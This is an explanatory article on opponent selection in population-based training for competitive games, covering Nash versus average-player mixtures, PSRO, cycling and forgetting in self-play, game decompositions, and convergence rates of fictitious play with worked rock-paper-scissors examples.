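# Nash mixtures and average opponents in population-based training

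## Populations, opponents and the two jobs a mixture does

Population-based training is a family of methods for teaching an agent, usually a neural network, to play a competitive game. The agent practises against a stored set of opponents, many of them earlier versions of itself, instead of only against its current self. Researchers have applied these methods to poker, first-person shooters, the strategy game StarCraft II and, more recently, language models.

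Unlike self-play, training against a set of stored agents requires choosing an opponent for each game. The training program usually draws the opponent from a mixture, which is a probability distribution over the stored agents. Two mixtures are common. The average player gives every stored agent equal probability. The Nash mixture uses probabilities that form an equilibrium of the games the stored agents play among themselves, and it may give many of those agents zero probability.

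### Games, payoffs and best responses

The theory is simplest for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a symmetric game, both players choose from the same strategies, and swapping seats swaps their scores. A strategy, or policy, is a complete way of playing, and in this literature it is usually a trained network. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write such a game as a function φ that takes two agents and returns a score for the first, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). If every game ends in a win or a loss, φ can be the probability that v beats w, minus one half. An agent that wins 70% of its games against another then scores 0.2, and the other scores −0.2.

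List the agents of a population down the side and across the top of a table, enter the expected score of each row agent against each column agent, and you have the population's payoff matrix. For rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, it is:

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against a given opponent or mixture. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 60% of the time. If the other 40% splits evenly between paper and scissors, paper wins 0.6 of its games and loses 0.2, for an average of 0.4. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.4, so paper is the best response. A best response can do badly against other opponents, as always playing paper does against scissors.

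A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a single mixture can be called an equilibrium if no strategy scores above zero against it on average. The one-third mixture is safe in this sense, but it only ties on average with a player who always plays rock, whereas paper would win every game.

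Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from that kind of safety. It is the amount a best-responding opponent can gain against the strategy, using anything the full game allows. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the rock-heavy mixture above has 0.4 and the one-third mixture has 0. Papers use different conventions, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Murphy averages over the two players, which gives 0.4 when both use the rock-heavy mixture. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add the two players' values and get 0.8. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, also add them, and call the result regret. In large games an exact best response is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers train an opponent to approximate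 it. The resulting figure is a lower bound, because a better-trained opponent might gain more.

Exploitability is defined over the full game, so a population's Nash mixture can be exploitable even if no member of the population can beat it. If a population contains only rock and paper, for example, its Nash mixture always plays paper, because paper beats rock. The exploitability of this mixture is 1, the worst possible, because scissors, which is in the full game but not yet in the population, beats paper.

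### Self-play

The simplest way to train a game-playing agent without human opponents is self-play, in which the agent plays a copy of itself. A learning algorithm looks for a change that lets the agent beat its current version, then makes the improved agent the next opponent. One network can play both sides. In chess, as Murphy explains, the program chooses Black's move by swapping the two sides' pieces in the input and using the same policy as for White.

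Besides being convenient, self-play always gives the agent an opponent at about the right level. Balduzzi and colleagues show why this matters in games where one skill rating per agent predicts the results, as Elo ratings roughly do in chess. An agent that already wins nearly every game against a far weaker opponent gets almost no learning signal, because small changes to its network hardly affect the result. Steadily stronger opponents maintain that signal. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, reached superhuman strength through self-play.

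The method assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier agents. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that always beats its latest self goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

### The population loop

The obvious fix is to store the old agents and keep playing against them. Lanctot and colleagues named the general procedure policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any routine that returns a good response to a given mixture of opponents. The procedure starts with one policy that moves at random, then repeats four steps.

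1. **Measure payoffs.** The members of the population play one another, and the average results fill in the payoff matrix.
2. **Choose a mixture.** A rule turns the matrix into a probability distribution over the members.
3. **Train a response.** A new agent learns by trial and error against opponents drawn from the mixture, one per game. The opponents do not change while it learns, so any standard reinforcement learning method for a single agent will do.
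4. **Add the new agent to the population.** After that only its own row and column of the matrix need filling in.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a rock-paper-scissors run that uses the Nash mixture in step 2. The population starts with only rock, so the response is paper. The Nash mixture is then all paper, so the next response is scissors. Once the population has all three moves, the mixture plays each a third of the time, which no strategy beats. In Murphy's version, the two players keep separate populations and start from different moves, and the run takes five generations to reach the same mixture.

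This description is useful largely because it shows that several older methods differ only in the rule at step 2. Putting all the weight on the newest agent gives self-play, equal weights give fictitious play (1951), and the Nash mixture gives double oracle (2003). Equal weights do not depend on the results, so a designer who uses them for training can skip step 1, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The Nash mixture needs the matrix, which grows with the square of the population for two players and has K to the power n cells for n players with K policies each. Lanctot and colleagues also built a parallel version that never stores the matrix. It fixes the number of generations in advance, trains them all at once and estimates the mixtures during training, but each learner responds to slightly out-of-date copies of the others.

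In some papers, a "meta-strategy" is a mixture, a "meta-strategy solver" is the rule in step 2, and an "empirical game" is the game that the payoff matrix describes.

### A second technique with the same name

Murphy uses "population based training" to mean training against a population of policies, as in the loop above. Many machine learning researchers will take the term to mean a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that govern how a network learns. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced that method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

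Jaderberg and colleagues' method trains many copies of a model in parallel, each with its own weights and settings. After enough training steps, a copy compares its performance with the rest. If it is doing badly, it takes the weights and settings of a better copy, a step they call "exploit" (unrelated to exploitability). It then changes those settings at random, which they call "explore", and continues training. This produces a schedule of settings that changes during training, in roughly the time of a single run. The copies don't need to play each other. They used the method on English-to-German translation and image generators as well as video games, and translation has no opponent to choose, so it has no payoff matrix or mixture.

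Some systems do both, which adds to the confusion. The For The Win agent plays a capture-the-flag mode of the shooter Quake III Arena. It trains a group of policies in parallel and, as Zhang and colleagues describe, draws each learner's teammates and opponents from that group. The learners also copy and mutate one another's settings, as in the 2017 method.

### Training target and yardstick

In the population loop, the next agent trains to beat the mixture from step 2, called the training mixture. To judge how good the population has become, researchers commonly select a mixture of its members, called the evaluation mixture, and measure its exploitability. Wang and colleagues point out that the rule for choosing mixtures therefore both directs the search for new strategies and evaluates what the search has found. A designer can use a different rule for each job.

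An evaluation mixture has other uses. Balduzzi and colleagues compare two populations by computing each one's equilibrium mixture against the other and reporting the resulting score. A designer who cares more about one agent than about the whole population can use the mixture as an opponent and report how the agent does against it.

Wang and colleagues object that measuring only the newest agent ignores the rest of the population. Lanctot and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a laser-tag game, where they measured how much reward policies lost when they played against players from a separate training run. On two maps the mixture lost 5.5% and 8.2%, while the newest policy alone lost 14.7% and 27%. On a third map the mixture did worse, losing 15.0% compared with 11.8% for the newest policy.

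Two candidate mixtures and two jobs give four pairings, and the population of rock and paper is enough to distinguish them. Its average player is half rock and half paper. The best response is paper, which gains 1/2, so a new agent trained against the average player becomes a second copy of paper. The Nash mixture is all paper, so a new agent trained against it becomes scissors. The table gives the exploitability of each evaluation mixture before and after the new agent joins.

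| Training mixture | Agent added | Judged by the average player | Judged by the Nash mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| average player | paper (again) | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1 → 1 |
| Nash mixture | scissors | 1/2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The 1/3 cell shows progress in a round that found no new strategy, because both training and evaluation used the average player. The second copy of paper only shifted the average from half paper to two-thirds paper, which happens to be harder to exploit. Measured by the Nash mixture, the round made no progress. That seems the fairer assessment of the search, though a designer who fields the average player really is better off. The example also makes average-player training look a little worse than it is, since it reaches scissors one or two rounds later, depending on how it breaks a tie.

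Published work uses different pairings. Classical fictitious play uses the average for both jobs, since its convergence guarantee concerns the average of everything played so far. Double oracle normally uses the Nash mixture for both. Balduzzi and colleagues trained one set of agents against the average player and another against the Nash mixture, and judged both by an equilibrium score. The remaining pairing is to train against the Nash mixture but report a mean win rate over all stored agents, perhaps without having thought of it as a choice. Wang and colleagues found that several earlier papers, one of them from their own group, had compared methods by scoring each with its own training mixture, so the methods were not scored by the same standard.

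Accounts of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, disagree about how it selects opponents. Murphy describes it as selecting them from a Nash mixture, while Zhang and colleagues say it weights opponents by win rate, for instance by favouring those the learner tends to lose to.

Lanctot and colleagues see a weakness in each mixture as a training target. Fictitious play ignores the quality of the policies it responds to and can keep generating the same response, while a policy trained against an equilibrium may learn nothing about the parts of the game that the equilibrium never reaches. If a designer uses the same rule to choose the mixture for training and for evaluation, the evaluation can miss the same weaknesses as the training, as the example with a second copy of paper shows. Using different rules gives a more independent check, but it tests the agents on something they did not train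 for, so a poor score could mean either that they learned badly or that they learned a different task well.

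## Cycles and forgetting

A learner that trains only against its current self can cycle, returning to strategies it has already abandoned while beating its latest opponent at every step. It can also forget how to beat opponents it used to beat. Cycling requires a game with cyclic structure, such as rock-paper-scissors, where even a perfect learner will cycle. Forgetting is a fault of the learner and can happen in a game with no cycles. Storing old agents as opponents helps with both problems, for different reasons.

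### Self-play in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, and each new generation is an exact best response to the one before it. The table shows five generations, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Generation | Strategy | Score against the previous generation | Score against the one before that | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rock | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | paper | 1 | – | 1 |
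| 2 | scissors | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | paper | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The sequence repeats every three generations, and exploitability never moves from 1.

A designer who tracked only each generation's score against the previous one would see a perfect record. The record would look the same if the agents were really improving, as in a game where the higher number wins and each generation picks a number one higher than the last. Only games against older agents can distinguish the two cases. The problem comes from the choice of opponent. Better learning would not fix it, because every response in the table is already the best one available.

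### Forgetting without a cycle

A learner can lose to its earlier versions even in a game without cycles, where one rating per agent predicts every result. If its rating rises from 10 to 12 and then falls to 9, it loses to both earlier versions. Neural networks are prone to this because all of a network's skills share the same weights, so training on one kind of position can damage its play in another. For instance, a chess program whose practice games all end early may gradually lose its endgame skill. Self-play can hide the decline because the opponent is a copy that gets worse at the same rate, so the score stays even.

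One way to tell cycling from forgetting is to ask whether some policy could have beaten the new opponent and kept the old wins. In rock-paper-scissors, no move beats both rock and paper, so a learner that switches to scissors to beat paper gives up its win over rock. In longer games such a policy often exists, because it can watch its opponent's early moves and adapt. Some apparent cycles among trained agents may therefore be forgetting. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) recount in *On the Limitations of Elo* that the AlphaStar team found self-play "is more forgetful" in StarCraft II.

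### Earlier work on coevolution

Researchers in competitive coevolution encountered cycling and forgetting before deep learning. Their programs evolve a set of strategies and score each one by its games against the others, so the standard of success shifts as the opponents change. *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (Rosin and Belew, 1997) introduced a "hall of fame" that saves good individuals from earlier generations as opponents for later ones. Rosin and Belew tested it, along with a method for picking a strong and varied sample of opponents, on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

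Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, described forgetting as the loss of a trait that the learner later needs. Their "Nash memory" keeps useful strategies and combines them into an equilibrium mixture whose quality never falls as the search continues. It also handles cycles if it has room for enough strategies. The guarantee originally covered only symmetric games, and Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) extended the method to asymmetric ones in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*. Both main candidates for a mixture were therefore in use by 2003, since drawing opponents evenly from a hall of fame is close to playing against the average player, and Nash memory produces a Nash mixture.

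### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues formally define the kinds of game involved. Here φ(v, w) is the score of agent v against agent w.

- A game is **transitive** if there is a rating function f such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). The agent with the highest rating is then the best response to every opponent.
- A game is **monotonic** if φ(v, w) = σ(f(v) − f(w)) for some increasing function σ. The Elo model has this form. Ratings still decide who wins, but large rating gaps stop mattering once the stronger agent wins nearly every game.
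- A game is **cyclic** if every agent's average score over all opponents is zero, or in symbols ∫ φ(v, w) dw = 0 for every v. Wins against some agents exactly offset losses against others.

Every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) explain in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that splitting a finite payoff matrix this way takes only arithmetic. Each agent's rating is the average of its row, and subtracting the rating differences from the matrix leaves the cyclic part.

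Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 80% of games. If we score each matchup as win probability minus one half, the winner scores 0.3. The row averages give ratings of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Match | Actual score | Predicted by ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B against C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C against A | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

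The cyclic part is a weak version of rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the full game, A beats both of the others, so best-response self-play would reach A and stay there. A cyclic part can make a learner cycle only if it is large enough, relative to the rating differences, to reverse some of the results.

The split also depends on how the designer measures scores. If the Elo model held exactly in this example, A would beat C in about 94% of games instead of 80%. The cyclic part would still be about 0.05 if scores were win probabilities, but it would be zero if they were log odds, because differences in Elo ratings add up exactly on that scale.

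A strategy's average score also depends on the population. Adding a second copy of scissors to rock, paper and scissors raises rock's average from 0 to 1/4 and lowers paper's from 0 to −1/4. Judged by average score, rock now looks more skilled than paper, even though the rules have not changed.

Hamilton and colleagues proved that when results do not fit a single rating scale, final Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A schedule with only A–B and B–C games ranks A first, whereas one with only B–C and C–A games ranks A last. In population-based training, the training mixture largely determines the schedule, so a rising Elo curve may partly reflect the choice of opponents.

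### The disc game

Rock-paper-scissors has only three pure strategies, but a neural network changes a little at a time. Balduzzi and colleagues' disc game is a continuous equivalent. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the score is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Agent v's payoff against agent w is the product of their distances from the centre of the disc and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats everyone in the half of the disc counterclockwise from it and loses to everyone in the other half. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle reproduce rock-paper-scissors, and moving them closer to the centre makes the results less one-sided. An agent at the centre ties with everyone, so its exploitability is zero.

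Self-play spirals outward from the centre of the disc. A learner at (v₁, v₂) that follows the gradient of its score against its current self moves in the direction (v₂, −v₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. With a step size of η, the new agent beats the old one by η|v|², so each step looks like an improvement. But the squared distance from the centre grows by a factor of 1 + η², and exploitability grows with that distance, so the learner becomes more exploitable. With a step size of 0.1, it circles the disc about every 63 steps, and each lap takes it about 37% further from the centre until it reaches the edge.

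The disc also shows why recent versions of an agent can make a cyclic game look transitive. A small cluster of agents away from the centre has a clear ranking, in which those further clockwise beat those behind them. The cycle appears only when the sample goes most of the way around. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) proves a general version of this for smooth games. If the spread of a cluster of similar agents is halved, the squared size of the transitive part falls about fourfold on average, while the squared size of the cyclic part falls at least sixteenfold. This does not hold for a cluster around a point where the self-play gradient is zero, such as the centre of the disc. A payoff matrix that covers only the last few checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that a game has no cycles.

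Bertrand and colleagues showed that, setting aside borderline cases, any finite set of agents in a disc game is fully cyclic if the agents' convex hull contains the centre and fully transitive otherwise. They also proved that any payoff matrix, once converted to log-odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive.

### Spinning tops

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people enjoy share a common shape. If a game's strategies are arranged vertically by strength, with width showing the amount of cyclic play at each level, the result resembles a spinning top. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because many styles of similar strength counter one another. The top is narrow because skill matters more than style among the strongest players.

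"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist in any game that gives players enough moves before the result is settled. In the proof, each strategy uses its early moves to encode an identification number that its opponent can read. Both players then look up the intended result in a table and play to win or lose as it specifies. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such strategies, and Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play these contrived strategies, so the proof does not establish how many cycles a learner will meet.

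"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" introduced Nash clustering to measure how much cyclic play there is at each level of strength. The method computes the Nash mixture of a population, puts every agent that has positive probability in the mixture into the first cluster, removes those agents, and repeats with the rest. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. Earlier clusters contain stronger agents, and larger clusters indicate more cyclic play. For example, a population might have a master who beats everyone, a novice who loses to everyone, and three middling players who beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Its clusters contain one, three and one agents, so it is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, like a spinning top.

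Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine games: small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, two forms of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For the board games, they generated about 1,000 agents per game by varying the search depth and random seed of search programs, and by adding agents that tried to lose. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middling strength. In Colonel Blotto, a game theory exercise in dividing troops among battlefields, clusters instead kept growing as strength increased.

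The StarCraft II agents came from AlphaStar's own training, which taught later agents to beat earlier ones, so the shape may reflect that training more than the game. Adding random noise to the results of a pure Elo game also made the clusters larger, so some of the measured width may come from noise, particularly where agents are evenly matched.

### How large a population needs to be

The spinning-top picture gives an argument for using a large population. Suppose strategies fall into layers, where each strategy beats everything in lower layers and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats every current member. The new strategy cannot come from below the highest layer in the population, and it can come from that layer only if it beats every member already there. If the population is large enough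 to hold the whole layer, such strategies eventually run out, and the next new member must come from a higher layer.

The population must be at least as large as the highest layer represented in it, or as the widest layer if the population has not yet passed that layer. In a monotonic game each layer holds one strategy, so self-play, which uses a population of one, is enough. A program that starts by imitating human play, or that uses search, begins in a higher layer and may need fewer stored opponents.

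Strategies in real games do not form such neat layers, but a similar result holds for Nash clusters. If a population includes a complete cluster, any strategy that beats every member of that cluster belongs to a stronger one. If it belonged to the same cluster or a weaker one, the cluster's equilibrium mixture would at least tie with it, which is impossible because a strategy that beats every agent in the mixture also beats the mixture.

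Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea by starting with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. No size was enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in the Elo game. A designer cannot use this result to choose a population size, because finding the size of the widest layer requires searching the whole game. The experiments also used a looser test than the proof, which requires a new strategy to beat every member of the population.

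### Later measurements

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in more than a billion online games between people. Nash clusters and counts of three-way cycles both peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, and a population of 50 was enough for simulated training to converge. But the "strategies" in this study, including those in the population of 50, are rating bands, not neural networks. Each band averages many players' styles, and neighbouring bands are so evenly matched that a small sampling error can reverse a result. Where two bands had no games between them, the researchers used Elo's prediction, which is transitive by construction. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), also used rating bands and found the same peak at middle ratings.

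In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) criticise counts of three-way cycles, citing the chess study among others, because such a count may not rise as results move further from a consistent ranking. They instead estimate the rating and cyclic parts of the results separately, with a measure of uncertainty for each.

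In tennis, the evidence for cycles depends on the method used. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) reports that, based on head-to-head records, about 12% of three-player groups in the men's game and 14% in the women's were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, found that a single-rating model predicted men's matches slightly better than a model that allowed cycles, with 65.8% accuracy against 65.2%. These findings can both hold, since upsets in short head-to-head records produce cycles even among players with a true ranking.

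StarCraft II looks less transitive. Lee and Chen's more flexible model predicted professional matches correctly 76.6% of the time, against 71.3% for the single-rating model. It also implied that more than 70% of three-player groups broke their transitivity condition. These groups need not be cycles, since a group breaks the condition if a player does better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker. Bertrand and colleagues likewise found that elite online chess was fully transitive when they kept only pairs with more than 80 games between them, while StarCraft II was less transitive even with a cutoff of 200.

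Go offers the clearest challenge to the spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rare near the top of the skill range. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a program that plays far above human level. Amateurs could beat these opponents, so amateurs, the adversaries and KataGo form a cycle. The cycle cannot extend to perfect play, because Go has no chance or hidden information. A perfect player therefore exists in principle, and no adversary could beat it over a pair of games with colours swapped. By the test of whether one policy could keep all the wins, KataGo's losses are a fault of the learner rather than a feature of the game.

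## Training against the average player

The oldest form of training against the average player is fictitious play, which George W. Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games. In every round, each player finds a best response to the uniform mixture of everything the opponent has played so far, and that response joins the record. If σₜ is the average after t rounds and b is a best response to it, the next average is

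σₜ₊₁ = (t / (t + 1)) σₜ + (1 / (t + 1)) b.

The new response gets a weight of 1/(t + 1), the same as every earlier one. A strategy that appears in several rounds counts once for each.

### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In a symmetric game, two players who open with the same move and break ties the same way have identical histories, so it is enough to follow one of them. For each move, the learner keeps a running total of the score that move would have earned against everything played so far, then plays the move with the highest total. Dividing the highest total by the number of rounds gives the exploitability of the average player. The run below opens with rock and breaks ties in the order rock, paper, scissors.

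| Round | Move | Times played (R, P, S) | Running totals (R, P, S) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.29 |
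| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 0.20 |

The learner plays rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times and rock seven times. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, shows that the runs keep growing by two rounds forever. While the learner plays scissors, the total for scissors stays at 2, because scissors ties with itself. Rock starts at −3 and gains a point per round, so it needs five rounds to catch up.

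The latest strategy is always a single move, so its exploitability stays at 1, exactly as in self-play. The average improves because the highest total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That total rises by two points every three runs, and since the runs keep getting longer, it is roughly ⅔√t after t rounds. The exploitability of the average is therefore about 0.67/√t. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds, a trivial number for a table with three moves but far too many if each round requires training a neural network.

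*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) treats the highest total as a kind of energy. If the players adjusted their strategies continuously, the energy would stay constant and exploitability would fall as 1/t. When they adjust in discrete rounds, they overshoot and the energy slowly rises.

### Robinson's theorem and the speed of convergence

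Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the exploitability of the average strategy in fictitious play goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whatever the opening moves and however the players break ties. Her theorem does not cover games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with three strategies per player in which fictitious play never converges.

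Even in zero-sum games, the theorem guarantees only that the average approaches the set of equilibria, and some games have many. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some of these games the average never settles on a single equilibrium, whatever the tie-breaking rule. In one such game, the first player has two moves, and every mixture that plays the first move between a quarter and three quarters of the time is an equilibrium. The average drifts around that range forever, more and more slowly. The drift does not harm exploitability, but it makes waiting for the average to stop moving an unreliable way to decide when to end training.

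Robinson gave no rate, but Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, derived one from her proof. In a game where one player has m strategies and the other has n, exploitability after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten strategies each, halving exploitability could take 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that exploitability falls as t^(−1/2) in every game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. At that rate, halving it would take only four times as many rounds.

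Daskalakis and Pan refuted the conjecture with a simple game. Each player names a number from 1 to n, and the first player scores a point if the numbers match. Many best responses tie in this game, and if the players break ties in the least helpful way, the rate is t^(−1/n). The construction is recursive, running the slow sequence for n − 1 numbers inside the game with n numbers. However, it depends heavily on how ties are broken. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono showed in 2021 that the same game converges at Karlin's rate if the players always break ties in a fixed order. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved Karlin's rate for a large family of generalised rock-paper-scissors games, with any tie-breaking rule, as long as both players start alike. For a while it seemed the conjecture might hold whenever ties were not broken adversarially.

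Wang found a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the opening move and the exploitability of fictitious play falls as t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long stretch while the totals in the next copy climb, then moves there and starts over at a higher total. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) proved that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player and no ties after the opening move, in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k). Halving exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 strategies and 256 times as many with 76. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

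It's unclear how much this matters for training game-playing agents. The slow games were all constructed deliberately, and when Daskalakis and Pan simulated fictitious play on games with random payoffs, it seemed to converge at Karlin's rate of t^(−1/2). Nobody has yet characterised the games for which that rate holds, so for any particular game it is a reasonable guess at best. I think the practical problem is the same either way, since a population usually has tens or hundreds of members and t^(−1/2) is already slow at that size.

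### Attempts to speed it up

Fictitious play wastes rounds by overshooting. In the table, scissors was the best response from round 5 to round 9, and by round 9 the average contained far too much of it. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023) has each player look one step ahead. The player finds the best response to the opponent's average and provisionally adds it to that average. It then finds the best response to the adjusted average and adds only that second response to its own average.

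In rock-paper-scissors with the same tie-breaking order, this produces rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. After these six rounds, the average plays each move exactly one third of the time and its exploitability is zero. Each round after the first requires two best responses, so the fair comparison is with round 11 of ordinary fictitious play, where exploitability is still 0.18.

The worst-case bound from Robinson's proof also applies to the anticipatory version, and Cloud and colleagues proved a rate of 1/t for cyclic games with three or four strategies. On 1,000 random games with 30 strategies per player, the anticipatory version was ahead about half the time after six best responses and essentially always after 130. The gains with neural networks were less consistent. In populations of 11 agents, the method lowered estimated exploitability from 10.6 to 7.4 in a simple fighting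 game where the most a player could win was 20, and made no real difference in a gridworld version of rock-paper-scissors. Few populations reach 130 members, so the random-game result may overstate the method's advantage.

In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) give the new response whichever weight leaves the average least exploitable, instead of always using 1/(t + 1). They set a small minimum weight to prevent the process from getting stuck. The algorithm converges at a rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. Comparing candidate weights requires the exploitability of each resulting mixture. This is simple arithmetic when the whole payoff matrix fits in a table, but in population training on a large game, each estimate could require another training run.

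### Three meanings of "average"

Robinson's theorem concerns a mixture of past strategies. A training program can play that mixture by drawing one past policy at the start of each game and keeping it until the game ends. It can also train a single policy to imitate how the past policies behaved. People also use "average" for the mean score of the population's members, which is a number rather than a policy.

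Drawing and imitating come to the same thing under a condition that Harold Kuhn identified in 1953. The player must have perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has seen and done during the game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, give the formula for the imitating policy. With equal weights on the past policies, the probability of action a in situation s is

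π(a | s) = Σₖ xₖ(s) βₖ(a | s) / Σₖ xₖ(s),

where βₖ(a | s) is the probability that past policy k takes the action, and xₖ(s) is the probability that policy k's own choices bring it to that situation.

The weights xₖ can greatly change how the average player behaves. Suppose a poker population has two members. One always raises, and folds if the opponent raises back. The other raises only 10% of the time, and then always calls. If one is drawn at random for each game, the opening raise comes in 55% of games. When the opponent raises back, the first member is ten times as likely to be playing as the second, so the average player folds 91% of the time. Averaging the two policies' tables directly would give 50%, which is much less exploitable at that point in the game. Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. In five runs of 400,000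 rounds, the weighted average reliably came much closer to equilibrium than an average that ignored how often each policy reached a situation.

The equivalence fails if the imitator forgets its own moves. For example, if one past agent always goes left twice and another always goes right twice, drawing one of them at random never produces a left followed by a right, but an imitator that can't remember its first move will produce one in a quarter of games. The equivalence can also fail if the same drawn policy plays several games in a row, since an opponent can then work out which policy it is facing.

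Against a fixed opponent, the average player's score equals the mean of the members' scores. If the members score 1, 0 and −1 against some agent, the average player scores 0 against it. The average player's exploitability, however, can be lower than the members' mean exploitability, because each member's is measured against its own worst opponent. Rock, paper and scissors each have an exploitability of 1, but a player who picks among them with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. The mean exploitability of individual agents is therefore a poor guide to the exploitability of their mixture.

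### Fictitious play with neural networks

Exact fictitious play must traverse the entire game in every round. Heinrich and colleagues' method, fictitious self-play, replaces both of its calculations with learning. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response from games against the opponents' average strategies, and supervised learning estimates each player's average strategy from records of that player's past behaviour. In a poker endgame with about ten million states, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

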